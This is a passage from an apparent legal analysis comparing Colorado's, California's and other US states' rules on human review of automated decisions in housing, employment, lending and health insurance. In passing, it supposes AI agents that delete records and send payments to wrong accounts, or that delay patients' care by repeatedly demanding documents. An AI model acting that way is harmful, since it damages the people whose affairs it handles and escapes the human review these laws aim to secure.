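To judge whether a review is commercially reasonable, the August draft told deployers to weigh seven factors together, with none of them decisive:

- the type of review needed
- the magnitude of the harm
- whether the adverse outcome is reversible
- the value of reviewing the available primary evidence
- the deployer's size and capacity
- the marginal cost and technical feasibility of the review
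- the availability of qualified reviewers

A deployer that refused a review had to prove its case with specific evidence. The employer facing 1,250 hours of reviews therefore couldn't rely on the total alone. It would have to show what each additional review cost and why a company of its size couldn't afford the expense. The draft didn't list the money saved by automation as a factor, but the attorney general could raise it under "capacity".

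The seven factors leave a lot of room for argument. A small landlord with one employee could cite its size and the lack of a qualified reviewer, and the tenant could reply that she is about to lose her home. The draft did not assign weights to the factors, so a business with an ordinary case would have trouble predicting the outcome.

The draft presumed that a review was commercially reasonable if the harm was "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The deployer could rebut this by showing that the review was technically or financially impossible, or that it couldn't change the outcome. The two lease examples apply the presumption to non-renewals without discussing whether the harm is severe or irreversible, which suggests that the attorney general meant to apply it generously to housing. The tenant in case A would very likely benefit. The draft didn't specify whether a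 job counts as a basic human need.

The presumption covers irreversible harm, but a deployer can defeat it by proving that a review couldn't change the outcome. Harm can be irreversible even when the outcome isn't. For example, an insurer can reverse its refusal to pay for repairs to an unsafe house, even though the family's injuries in the meantime are permanent. But if the outcome itself is final, the deployer could escape the review because its software had acted irrevocably. This defense is easier to raise when an agent completes a transaction within seconds.

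The second lease example also mistakenly gives the reviewer the "particularly high burden" of justifying a refusal to audit the software. The rule itself places the burden of proof on the deployer, which is clearer and makes more sense, since the reviewer shouldn't also have to argue the company's case against an audit.

### Stays, deadlines and records

The August draft required the deployer to stay the adverse outcome, "where possible", while it corrected inaccurate data or conducted a review. The draft didn't define "possible" or let the affected person apply to anyone for a stay, so the deployer would decide whether one was possible. The landlord in case A could grant a stay by letting the tenant remain and not offering her apartment to anyone else. The company in case B couldn't stay a payment that had already reached the wrong account. Staney's list of the adopted deadlines doesn't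 include a stay, so a tenant would need to check the adopted rule before counting on one.

The landlord has 30 days after the decision to send the tenant its notice. Under the August draft, it then had up to 45 days to respond to a correction request and another 45 to finish a review. If the tenant made the two requests one after the other, she could wait 120 days from the decision to the final answer, even if she replied immediately each time. She could shorten this to 75 days by making both requests together, which the draft allowed her to do through the same form or link.

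The final answer had to state whether the reviewer had confirmed or overridden the decision, what type of review it was, and which factors the reviewer had considered and why. The reasons had to address the person's evidence and couldn't simply repeat the software's general logic. This requirement is useful because it would make a standard letter risky. If the tenant had sent proof that the payments weren't hers, a landlord could hardly reply that "our system considers payment history."

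The deployer also had to record the reviewer's identity, authority and training, the times of the review, the primary evidence available, and the reviewer's access to information about the software. The record had to include the result and a written justification. The times are probably the most revealing item. If a reviewer closed 40 cases in 20 minutes, the attorney general would have good reason to doubt that the reviewer had weighed the evidence.

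Thornhill wanted records of what reviewers considered. The August list came close, but it asked for the evidence available to the reviewer, who may not have opened every document. The written justification would partly show what the reviewer considered if it cited particular documents. The draft didn't require the deployer to send the full record to the affected person, so she would normally see only the answer.

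The draft also treated a reversal as a sign that the review had been meaningful, but it set no minimum reversal rate. A deployer that never reverses a decision would have only its records to show that its reviews were meaningful.

### Too soon for business, too weak for consumer groups

Businesses complained most sharply about how little time they would have to prepare. AFSA (2026), which represents consumer lenders, warned that its members might have two months or less once the requirements were settled. It singled out human review, which needs qualified reviewers, training, access to primary evidence and a system for tracking cases. The warning proved accurate, since there are only 43 days between the adoption of the rules and 1 January.

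The Chamber asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published, or a grace period, or staged deadlines. It suggested that a staged schedule begin with the duties that have the most impact, such as meaningful human review. That order would help affected people, but it would give lenders the least time to prepare for the duty that AFSA described as demanding.

The interim draft kept the January date. In a cover letter, the Department promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses came into compliance. The Chamber replied that such a statement doesn't bind future enforcement or define either term. Both points are correct, and the election of a new attorney general makes the promise less dependable. For now, the pause in the xAI case gives businesses more protection from penalties than the letter does.

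The privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America, and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments urging stronger rules. EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams also testified at the October hearing.

The August draft made evasion a reasonable concern. It let the deployer's own reviewer choose between checking the software and weighing the evidence, and the store card example showed how quickly a software check could end the matter. The draft required deployers to provide appeal instructions when they refused a request for data or a correction, but it provided no further appeal when a reviewer upheld the original decision. A tenant who believed the reviewer had merely repeated the agent's conclusion would have to complain to the attorney general.

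## California: the right to opt out and the human appeal that can replace it

A California business can choose to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, so a tenant there may have no right to a human review, even if software made the whole decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) also narrowed its rules considerably between its first formal draft of November 2024 and the final text, *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026).

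### Who has to comply

The regulations apply to a "business" as the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines it, which is a for-profit company that does business in the state and meets any of three tests. The company must have annual gross revenue above about $26.6 million, which the state adjusts for inflation; buy, sell or share the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year; or earn at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Government bodies and many nonprofits fall outside the definition.

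The revenue test exempts many landlords. With 400 apartments at $2,500 a month each, the landlord in case A would take in $12 million a year. It would need almost 900 apartments at that rent to reach the threshold, so unless it met one of the other tests, it would have no duties to its tenants under these rules. In Colorado, the same landlord would have to comply whatever its size.

CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* estimates that 5,233 firms, or 10 percent of the businesses the agency regulates, will have to follow the ADMT rules. The figure is a rough guess based on the agency's own "knowledge and expertise".

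California covers a decision only if it results in the provision or denial of one of the listed services or opportunities, such as housing or a job. Employment includes hiring, promotion, pay, suspension and dismissal. The list excludes advertising and housing decisions based solely on whether a unit is vacant and the payment has arrived. The agent in case A also weighs complaints and messages, so a larger landlord using it couldn't rely on the housing exclusion.

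California's rules cover worse terms less clearly than Colorado's do. The California definition expressly includes pay, but a tenant offered a renewal at a much higher rent has received housing, and she would have to argue that the price amounts to a denial. The rules also cover less lending than the definition suggests, because the CCPA exempts information covered by the federal financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and that exemption carries over to the ADMT rules. Insurers must comply only for information that the state's Insurance Code doesn't govern, such as job applicants' data.

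### The human involvement test

California's definition of ADMT depends on what it means to "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business does this when it uses the software's output to make a decision without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, that person must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
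- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A clerk who mails a refusal to everyone below the cut-off fails this test because the clerk analyzes nothing. One who reads every file but must obey the cut-off also fails, because that clerk has no authority to change the decision. A property manager who understands what a score of 55 means, reads the tenant's file and is free to renew the lease anyway would pass. The scoring software would then not be ADMT, and none of the rights below would apply. Colorado's law could still cover the manager's decision, since it applies to software that materially influences a human.

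Businesses and advocates both tried to change the test. Some businesses wanted it to depend on whether the reviewer was equipped to analyze outputs, without requiring a look at each result. They also argued that a reviewer couldn't read all the "relevant" information. CPPA's *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects the agency's replies to the last round of comments, shows that the agency kept its wording and said a reviewer doesn't have to analyze "all" information.

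Advocates worried about automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer, and asked the CPPA to require that reviewers have enough time and resources. The agency replied that analyzing an output already includes "devoting the necessary time and resources". That reading would help someone challenge a reviewer who approved 200 refusals in an hour. But it is the agency's interpretation, and the test sets no minimum time or caseload limit.

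The definition of ADMT excludes ordinary tools such as calculators, databases and spreadsheets, as long as they don't replace human decision-making. The November 2024 draft gave two examples, which the agency later deleted as unnecessary. A business that used a spreadsheet to find what its best managers had in common, and then promoted junior staff with the same traits, was using ADMT, but a manager who used a spreadsheet to add up scores that other managers had given was not.

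### Notice, opt-out and access

The business must first give a "pre-use notice" before or when it collects the information it plans to process. If it already holds the information for another purpose, it must give notice before using it in the new way. Suppose the landlord in case A is large enough for the rules to apply. It collected payment records to manage rent, so it must notify its tenants before an agent uses those records to decide on renewals.

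The notice must state the specific purpose, and "to make a significant decision" is too vague. The notice must also explain which categories of personal information affect the output, what kind of output the software produces, how the business uses that output, and how the business will make decisions about people who opt out. The business may leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken its security or fraud prevention.

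A business must offer at least two ways to opt out, and one must match the way it usually deals with the person. If it operates online, it must provide an opt-out form linked from the notice, and a cookie banner isn't enough. It can't require the person to create an account or verify her identity to opt out. It can refuse a request that it reasonably believes is fraudulent, if it documents the belief and explains it to her.

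If she opts out before the agent processes her data, the landlord must not start the processing. If she opts out later, the landlord has up to 15 business days to stop and must tell its service providers to stop too. The regulations don't require the landlord to redo a decision already made, so opting out after the non-renewal letter arrives may achieve little. They also set no standard for the alternative process, beyond requiring the business to describe it and forbidding retaliation.

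The third right is access to an explanation. If she asks, the landlord must explain why it used the software, what the outcome was, how it used the output, and the software's logic in enough detail for her to understand how it processed her information. The explanation may include her score and the parameters behind it. The landlord has 45 days to respond, or 90 if it tells her why it needs longer. California's rule comes closer to requiring reasons than the Colorado statute does, though a business that used ADMT on her more than four times in a year may send a summary.

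She can also use the CCPA's older right to correct her data. If the landlord got the late-payment record from another company and has no documents to support it, her statement that it is wrong may be enough to establish that. The landlord must then either give her the source's name or tell the source that the information is wrong, which could keep the same error from appearing in her next application.

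These rights depend on the tenant remembering the pre-use notice. The November 2024 draft required a second notice within 15 business days of certain adverse decisions, telling people that ADMT had made the decision and how to appeal if an appeal was available. CPPA removed this requirement to reduce the number of notices, reasoning that people would still get the notice before ADMT was used. The earlier notice is a weak substitute because a tenant may have received it a year before, when she had no reason to care about it, and the non-renewal letter need not mention software. Colorado requires a notice after the adverse outcome.

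### How the human appeal works

A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal the decision to a human reviewer. To rely on this human appeal exception, it must designate a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output of the software that made the decision. The reviewer must analyze that output and any other information relevant to changing the decision. The reviewer must also consider whatever the person submits in support of the appeal, and may consider other sources. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision based on this analysis.

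The business must tell people about the appeal in the pre-use notice, in place of the opt-out instructions, and clearly explain how to submit one. The method must be easy, take few steps and let people supply information. The business must confirm receipt within 10 business days and respond within 45 calendar days, which it can extend to 90 if it gives notice and an explanation. It must verify who is appealing and may deny the appeal if it can't do so within the first 45 days.

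The draft had required a "qualified" reviewer who understood the decision and its consequences for the person. The agency replaced that requirement with knowledge of the software's output. In case A, the reviewer must know what the agent's score represents but need not know how losing an apartment would affect a family. The exception also doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of whoever set up the software. Nor does it suspend the decision during the appeal, so a tenant with 60 days' notice could lose her home before a 90-day appeal ended.

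The California appeal is stronger than Colorado's review in one respect. A Colorado deployer can refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable, but a California business that relies on the exception can't refuse an appeal on that ground, because it may withhold the opt-out only if it offers the appeal. If it refused appeals because of their cost, it would presumably lose the exception and have to let people opt out.

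### Why the appeal is not a right

The regulations create a right to opt out and a right to access, and the appeal appears only as an exception to the right to opt out. Several summaries wrongly present the appeal as something that every consumer can demand. Morgan Lewis' *CPPA Board Finalizes New Rules on ADMT, Cybersecurity Audits, and Risk Assessments* (2025) lists "the right to appeal ADMT decisions" beside notice and the opt-out, and a summary in the National Law Review has a heading on "Opt-Out and Appeal Rights". The confusion may have arisen because the regulations define a "request to appeal ADMT" and set deadlines for it, but that definition refers back to the exception.

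The business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. A tenant can't stop the AI agent from scoring her if her landlord offers an appeal instead of an opt-out. If the landlord offers an opt-out and she doesn't use it, she can't insist on an appeal after she loses her lease. This arrangement probably comes from the CCPA, whose instruction to the agency to write ADMT rules covers access and opt-out rights but doesn't mention appeals.

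Many businesses will likely prefer to offer the appeal, because it lets them process everyone the same way and use staff time only on those who object. With an opt-out, they would have to maintain a second way of making decisions for an unknown number of people.

### Hiring, admissions, work and pay

Two further exceptions allow a business to offer neither an opt-out nor an appeal. The first covers hiring and admission to academic or vocational programs. It applies only if the business uses the software solely to assess a person's ability to perform at work or in the program, and the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate on the basis of protected characteristics.

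The second exception covers assigning work and setting pay, on similar conditions. The business must use the software only for that task, and the software must work and not unlawfully discriminate. The exception doesn't cover promotion, demotion, suspension or dismissal, so an employer that uses software to fire people must offer an opt-out or an appeal. Assigning work is a covered decision only for employees, so a driver who works as an independent contractor has no rights under these rules over which jobs the software offers. Pay decisions are covered for contractors too.

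Both exceptions were harder to use in the 2024 draft. The software had to be necessary for the purpose. The business also had to evaluate the software or review the vendor's evaluation, and adopt policies and training to keep it accurate and nondiscriminatory. The final text requires only that the software work and not unlawfully discriminate. CPPA described this as a flexible standard that takes fewer steps to meet.

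An employer can now claim the exception without testing the software, and it is at fault only if the software turns out to discriminate or not to work. A rejected applicant would have trouble showing either, because she can request an explanation of how the software handled her application but can't see how it treated other applicants. Hiring is one of the most common uses of automated screening, yet California may not give a rejected candidate the human review she could request under Colorado's law.

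### The fraud exception that did not survive

The November 2024 draft also excused businesses from offering the opt-out when ADMT was necessary for security, fraud prevention or physical safety and they used it solely for those purposes. The agency deleted this exception before finalizing the regulations, though another National Law Review summary wrongly lists it as part of the final text.

CPPA explained that it had meant the exception only for profiling of workers, students and people in public places, which the final rules no longer cover. An earlier CPPA fact sheet supports this, as it lists the exception under those kinds of profiling and not under covered decisions. However, the 2024 draft was worded more broadly and could be read to apply the exception to covered decisions too.

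Businesses asked the agency to restore the exception, arguing that an opt-out would weaken systems that protect customers and create openings for criminals. The agency answered that businesses can refuse fraudulent opt-out requests and use the human appeal exception. The first answer is only partly convincing, because a bank may not be able to tell that a request is fraudulent until its software has examined the account. The second is better, because a business that offers an appeal can keep running fraud checks on every customer and have a human correct the mistakes. Colorado more simply excluded fraud prevention from its covered decisions.

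### From the 2024 draft to the final text

CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024) covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, meaning its output was a key factor. This included software that produced a score a manager used as a primary factor. The draft also applied to decisions about insurance, criminal justice and essential goods such as groceries and medicine. It regulated extensive profiling, including for targeted advertising, and the use of personal information to train ADMT, even when no covered decision followed.

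The agency took comments until 19 February 2025 and published a revised text on 9 May. The revision changed "facilitate" to "replace", dropped the extra decisions, the profiling and the training uses, and moved the compliance date to January 2027. The agency made no further substantive changes after a second comment period ended on 2 June, and its board adopted the regulations on 24 July.

CPPA justified most of these cuts by saying they would "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It also wanted to concentrate on the riskier uses, where no human is involved, and to align the rules with other jurisdictions. It left open the possibility of revisiting the definitions. Revisions to the whole package, which mostly concerns cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, cut CPPA's estimate of ten-year compliance costs from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. The ADMT rules account for about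 $448 million of the lower figure.

CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, had argued that the draft rules exceeded the agency's authority and encroached on the work of the legislature and the governor. Even after the May revision, one commenter contended that the agency could regulate only fully automated systems. CPPA pointed out that the CCPA calls for rules on a business's use of ADMT without limiting them to decisions made "solely" by software. That reading of the statute is sound, and it implies that the agency chose to narrow the rules and was not legally required to.

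Another commenter feared that the definition would include agentic AI tools that automate routine business functions. The agency replied that the ADMT requirements apply to such tools to the extent a business uses them as ADMT to make a covered decision.

Consumer and worker advocates thought the revision had severely weakened the rules. Some compared the revised rules to New York City's Local Law 144, on automated hiring tools, which they said employers had avoided by citing minimal human involvement. They wanted the rules to cover software that assists a human, because people tend to over-rely on it. Others called the changes a concession to industry pressure and asked the agency to restore the original draft.

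In 2025, the agency maintained that its rules still gave consumers and workers the strongest privacy protections in the country. Colorado's new law now covers a wider range of automated decisions, including those in which a human takes part.

### What the rules encourage businesses to do

A California business can avoid the ADMT rules by having a human truly consider each decision before it takes effect. The appeal therefore matters most for systems that decide alone, like the agent in case A. The reviewer's duties on appeal closely resemble the human involvement test. The reviewer must understand the output, weigh it with other information and have the power to change the result. The main differences are that the appeal happens after the decision and only for people who ask for it.

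Those differences greatly affect cost. Suppose a property company receives 20,000 rental applications a year. If a manager spends 15 minutes on each, the company needs 5,000 hours of staff time. If software makes every decision and 5 percent of applicants appeal, the company needs 500 hours, assuming each appeal takes half an hour. Automating every decision and hearing appeals is therefore cheaper at high volumes, but a company that makes few decisions, or whose mistakes would be expensive, may still prefer to involve a human from the start.

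A third route is to claim human involvement that doesn't exist. Legally, a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", as the CPPA says. But a business that makes the claim sends no pre-use notice and answers no access requests, so a rejected applicant can't tell whether a manager read her file carefully. The agency would probably need an investigation or an insider's complaint to discover the false claim.

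California keeps one check that Colorado abandoned. Before using ADMT for a covered decision, a business must complete a risk assessment that weighs the benefits against the risks to people's privacy. For uses that began before 2026 and have continued, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. It must review each assessment at least every three years. The assessment could reveal that a renewal agent is badly designed before the agent sends any letters. The agency removed draft language that would have required businesses to evaluate the need for human involvement as part of the assessment.

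### Colorado and California compared

The CPPA and the California attorney general can both enforce the regulations, because violating them violates the CCPA. A tenant can file a sworn complaint with the CPPA, but she can't sue over her ADMT rights, because the CCPA lets individuals sue only over certain data breaches.

| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Deployers of any size, apart from exempt sectors | For-profit businesses that meet a CCPA threshold |
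| **Trigger** | Software materially influences a decision with an adverse outcome, even if a human takes part | Software makes the decision without human involvement, whatever the outcome |
| **Domains** | Financial services, housing, education, employment, health care, insurance, essential government services | Financial and lending services, housing, education, employment, health care |
| **What a person can demand** | Human review, to the extent commercially reasonable | An opt-out, or an appeal if the business offers that instead |
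| **Timing** | Notice before use and within 30 days of an adverse outcome; review finished within 45 days of the request | Notice before use only; answer to an appeal within 45 days, or 90 with an explanation |
| **Reviewer** | Trained, able to override the decision, considers available primary evidence, doesn't default to the output, gets no help from ADMT | Understands the output, analyzes it with other relevant information, considers the person's evidence, able to change the decision |
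| **Exceptions** | Reviews that aren't commercially reasonable; fraud prevention and cybersecurity; most health-care providers and insurers, except in employment decisions | No opt-out or appeal for some hiring, admission, work assignment and pay decisions; no general fraud exception |
| **Enforcement** | Attorney general only; up to $20,000 per violation; 60 days to cure until 2030; currently paused by a court order | CPPA and attorney general; up to $2,663 per violation, or $7,988 if intentional, at 2025 rates; no guaranteed time to cure |

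## What other states provide

Minnesota and Connecticut come closest to Colorado's right to human review. Both let people challenge certain automated decisions a company has made, but neither requires a human to reconsider them. Many privacy laws in other states let people opt out of automated profiling but don't require human review. A growing number of health-insurance laws require a clinician to make or check a denial before the patient receives it.

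### Minnesota's right to question a result

The Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act, which has applied since 31 July 2025, regulates "profiling", or automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things like a person's finances, health or reliability. When a company uses profiling to grant or deny something like housing or a loan, the person has "the right to question the result of the profiling", according to the Minnesota Legislature's *Consumer Digital and Data Privacy*.

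She can also ask why the profiling led to that decision and review the data behind it. If feasible, the company must tell her what she could have done to get a different result and what she could do next time. The Colorado statute doesn't require companies to give this information, which may be more useful than a review to someone who plans to apply again.

If the decision was based on inaccurate data, the company must correct the data and have the decision "reevaluated based upon the corrected data". The tenant in case A could have the stranger's late payments removed and her renewal decided again, but the landlord could let the agent make the new decision. If the agent judged a tenant too harshly on accurate data, she could ask for reasons, but the Act doesn't entitle her to a new decision.

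Minnesota's attorney general interprets the right to "question" a decision broadly. The office's *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act* tells residents that they may "contest" a decision, and its *MCDPA Template Letter* includes a request for a review of the outcome. On that interpretation, a company must do more than acknowledge the question, but it still has no duty to assign a trained person to the review.

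Unlike Colorado's appeal, the Act's appeal covers how the company handled a tenant's request, not whether she should have gotten the apartment. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Consumer Personal Data Rights*, a company has 45 days to act on a request or explain why it won't, and the person can then appeal that refusal within the company. The company has 45 days to answer the appeal and can extend this by 60, so if a landlord refuses a tenant's request on the last day, she could wait 150 days, plus the time she takes to appeal. If she loses, the landlord must tell her how to complain to the attorney general.

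The Act's definition of a significant decision includes decisions about insurance, health care, criminal justice and jobs, but its exemptions remove much of that list. The Act exempts insurers, banks, government bodies, most health records, and data about job applicants and employees. Small businesses are also exempt from these duties. A larger company must comply only if it handles the data of at least 100,000 Minnesotans a year, or 25,000 if it earns more than a quarter of its revenue from selling data. A landlord with several hundred apartments would fall far below both thresholds.

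### Connecticut's version

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) adds a similar right to the state's privacy law from 1 July 2026. A person can "question the result of such profiling", learn the reason for the decision and review her data, but each of these rights applies only "if feasible". In Minnesota, that condition applies only to the advice about getting a different result, which Connecticut doesn't require at all. Connecticut also limits correction and re-evaluation under this right to housing decisions.

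But Connecticut's law covers more landlords. It applies to any company that handles the data of 35,000 residents, or that handles "sensitive data" for purposes other than completing a payment. The amended definition of sensitive data includes Social Security and driver's license numbers, which landlords commonly collect to screen applicants. So the landlord in case A would probably have to comply in Connecticut. The tenant could then have her file corrected and her renewal reconsidered, though again possibly by the agent.

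The exemptions resemble Minnesota's. They cover insurers, most banks, health-care providers and plans subject to HIPAA, colleges, nonprofits, and data about job applicants and workers. Both states also exempt credit-report information to the extent that federal credit-reporting law regulates its use. If the record of late payments came from a credit bureau, the landlord might argue that the tenant should use her federal rights instead.

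Connecticut amended its privacy law again in 2026. The changes described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* mostly concern location data, deletion and facial recognition, and don't affect the right to question a result.

### Opting out, and the word "solely"

Virginia's 2021 privacy law, a model for many other states, lets people opt out of profiling used for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Connecticut's 2022 law covered only "solely automated decisions". Suppose a landlord's software rejects an applicant and a clerk clicks "confirm" without opening the applicant's file. Under the Connecticut wording, the landlord could argue that the applicant had no right to opt out because the clerk's click meant the decision was not solely automated.

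The 2025 amendment replaced "solely" with "any". PYMNTS concludes that companies can no longer avoid the rule by keeping a human nominally involved, which is correct when a clerk only clicks to approve. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon says people can now opt out even when humans help make the decision. This is less certain, because the amended text still requires an "automated decision". A landlord whose manager reads every file and often departs from the score could argue that the manager makes the decision. Minnesota's opt-out also omits "solely", so it leaves the same question open.

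Timing limits these opt-outs more than the wording does. Minnesota and Connecticut give companies up to 45 days to act on an opt-out request, although Minnesota requires them to act sooner if feasible. A landlord can decide on a rental application within days, so an applicant who opts out when she applies may be refused before the landlord has to stop the profiling. Opting out works better for decisions that recur on a known date, such as a lease renewal.

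### Clinicians before a denial

Health insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 93 insurers in 16 states by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners. Among companies selling individual major medical policies, 68 percent were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 71 percent were using or exploring it for utilization management, the wider process of deciding whether care is necessary.

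States have responded by restricting what software can deny. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, provides that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. According to AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), which reproduces the enacted text, only a physician or other licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide what is medically necessary. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill explains that the state already had a similar rule for human staff. SB 1120 mainly clarified that an insurer can't avoid the rule by giving the decision to software.

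The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025), which took effect on 1 October 2025, uses nearly the same words but doesn't limit them to medical necessity. Software used in utilization review "may not deny, delay or modify health care services". The bill also requires insurers to report every quarter how many denials they issued, whether they used software in making them, and how many they reversed on reconsideration. The requirement to report software use shows that the legislature expected software to play some part in denials. A regulator could use these reports to see whether insurers that rely on software reverse their denials more often.

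Texas has the broadest wording. The enrolled text of its 2025 law bars a company reviewing care for an insurer from using an automated system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". The law still allows software for administrative support and fraud detection. It applies to health plans issued or renewed since the start of 2026 and lets the insurance commissioner inspect a company's use of automated systems at any time.

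It is unclear whether Texas allows software to recommend a denial to a doctor. The legislature removed a ban on suggesting or recommending denials from an earlier version of *S.B. No. 815*, which implies that recommendations are allowed. But if a doctor usually follows the recommendation, the software has arguably "partly" made the decision. An insurer would be safer having its software collect the records and leave the conclusion to the doctor.

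The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to review each denial that concerns medical necessity individually before the insurer issues it. The director "shall exercise independent medical judgment", so advice from another person or a program can't be the only basis for the denial. An earlier version would have banned the use of AI to deny care. The final law doesn't mention AI, and it lets the director read a program's recommendation and agree with it. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) confirms that the law is now in effect and describes it as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. That is a fair description of the result, but the director has the same duty when the recommendation comes from a nurse or a paper checklist.

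Seven more states followed in 2026, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026): Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Washington's law took effect on 11 June and Iowa's on 1 July, and Alabama's was due to start on 1 October. Those in Colorado, Georgia and Utah start on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's starts on 1 January 2028. Colorado's right to human review, from which most health plans are exempt, starts on the same day as its insurance law.

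Washington's law, for example, lets a health plan use AI to approve prior authorization requests under certain conditions, but a licensed provider must review a request before the plan denies it as medically unnecessary, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026). PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* adds that the reviewer must evaluate the patient's clinical history, the provider's recommendation and individual circumstances.

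This arrangement suits AI agents fairly well when the harm comes from a refusal. An insurer's agent could approve routine requests in seconds and pass the rest to a clinician. The arrangement would not help the customers in case B, who were harmed because the agent deleted records and sent payments. A rule for that agent would have to require a human's approval before it took such actions.

Most of the insurance laws restrict only denials based on medical necessity, so an agent may still be able to reject a request because a form is missing or the policy excludes the treatment. An agent could also delay care by repeatedly asking for more documents. California bans software from delaying care and lets insurers request only information that is reasonably necessary.

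### One refused operation under two kinds of law

Suppose a surgeon asks an insurer to approve a back operation. The insurer's AI agent reads the records, concludes that the patient should try physical therapy first, and drafts a refusal. But it missed a note showing that she has already had six months of therapy.

Under California's SB 1120, the insurer can't send the refusal based on the agent's judgment. A clinician must consider the surgeon's recommendation, the patient's history and her circumstances. The insurer has five business days to decide after it receives the information it needs, or at most 72 hours if waiting would seriously threaten her health. If the clinician finds the note and approves the operation, the patient may never know that the agent was wrong.

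If the clinician also refuses, the insurer must tell the surgeon within 24 hours and write to the patient within two business days. The insurer must give the clinical reasons and tell her how to file a grievance. The surgeon also gets the responsible clinician's name and direct telephone number, and so can call to point out the note.

Suppose the insurer only has to offer a review after the refusal, on terms like Colorado's. The agent sends the refusal immediately. The patient then has to learn that the missing therapy record was the problem and ask for a review. If she never asks, the refusal stands. Even if she asks on the first day, the insurer can take 45 days to answer. A stay wouldn't get her the operation in the meantime, because suspending a refusal doesn't approve the operation.

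A stay of the insurer's decision would, however, help a patient already receiving treatment, such as someone in a rehabilitation hospital, because it would keep the treatment going. California provides something close to an automatic stay. If an insurer decides during treatment to stop covering it, the care can't end until the patient's own provider knows of the decision and has agreed on a suitable care plan.

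Requiring a clinician to review a request before it is refused takes more work than reviewing refusals only when patients ask, just as reading every rental application does. If the agent would refuse 1,000 requests and 5 percent of those patients would ask for a review, clinicians must consider 1,000 cases instead of 50. In return, they also check the other 950, including those of patients too ill or confused to complain.

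That check depends on the clinician's attention. A doctor with a well-written refusal on the screen and dozens more waiting may sign it without looking for the therapy note. None of the four statutes sets a minimum time for considering a case. Arizona's wording is especially risky because it has the medical director "review the denial", which suggests that someone or something has already proposed one. When the patient requests a review, it at least starts with her explanation of what went wrong.

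A state can provide both an initial decision by a human and an appeal to someone outside the company, as Texas does for patients. An insurer's denial notice there must explain how to appeal to an independent review organization. Colorado's general right to review provides neither.

### New York's repealed rules for state agencies

New York twice enacted a requirement for human review of government software and twice repealed it before it took effect. The first version, in the New York State Assembly's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2024), known as the LOADinG Act, barred state agencies from using an automated system for public benefits, or for anything with a material effect on people's rights or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review".

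Colorado also uses the phrase "meaningful human review", but to mean reconsidering one person's adverse outcome. In New York's act, it meant ongoing control of the decision process by trained people who understood the system's limits and could change any decision, and a benefits applicant wouldn't have had to request it. The act didn't specify whether those people had to read every case, so an agency might have argued that supervising the system and checking a sample was enough.

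Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's LOADinG Act in December 2024. In February 2025 she signed an amendment that removed its provisions on human review and impact assessments, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reports. A second law restored both in part in December 2025 and extended them to local government. In February 2026 another amendment, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), repealed them.

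State agencies still have to publish lists of the software they use in employment decisions, and local bodies must do so "to the extent feasible". The state also keeps an inventory of its AI systems. Neither the lists nor the inventory gives someone who has lost a benefit a way to have a human reconsider the decision.

The protections for public employees survived. Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, which criticizes them as a barrier to efficient government, explains that an agency may not transfer its employees' current duties to an AI system. This may indirectly keep humans in some decisions. If a caseworker now decides who qualifies for emergency housing, the agency would have trouble handing that decision to an AI agent. But the protection exists for the caseworker's benefit, expires on 1 July 2028, and doesn't stop the caseworker from deferring to a computer's recommendation.

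### Vetoed bills

Virginia nearly adopted a law much like the 2024 Colorado Act. House Bill 2094 would have imposed duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI and let people appeal adverse decisions. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025, arguing that the bill was too rigid for a fast-changing industry, that it would burden start-ups and smaller firms, and that existing laws already protected consumers. Colorado's legislature responded to similar complaints by dropping most of the duties but keeping human review.

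California's Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. Employers that relied mainly on software for such a decision would have needed a human to review it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025, objecting that its notice duties would cover even harmless tools and that its restrictions were too broad. He also pointed to California's newly approved regulations, though under these a worker may have to wait until after being fired to appeal.

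### Rules without an appeal

Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, to bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. Employers must also tell workers and applicants when they use AI for decisions such as hiring and promotion. A candidate who suspects bias can bring a discrimination claim. If the software instead missed ten years of experience on her résumé, the amendment gives her no right to have a person read it.

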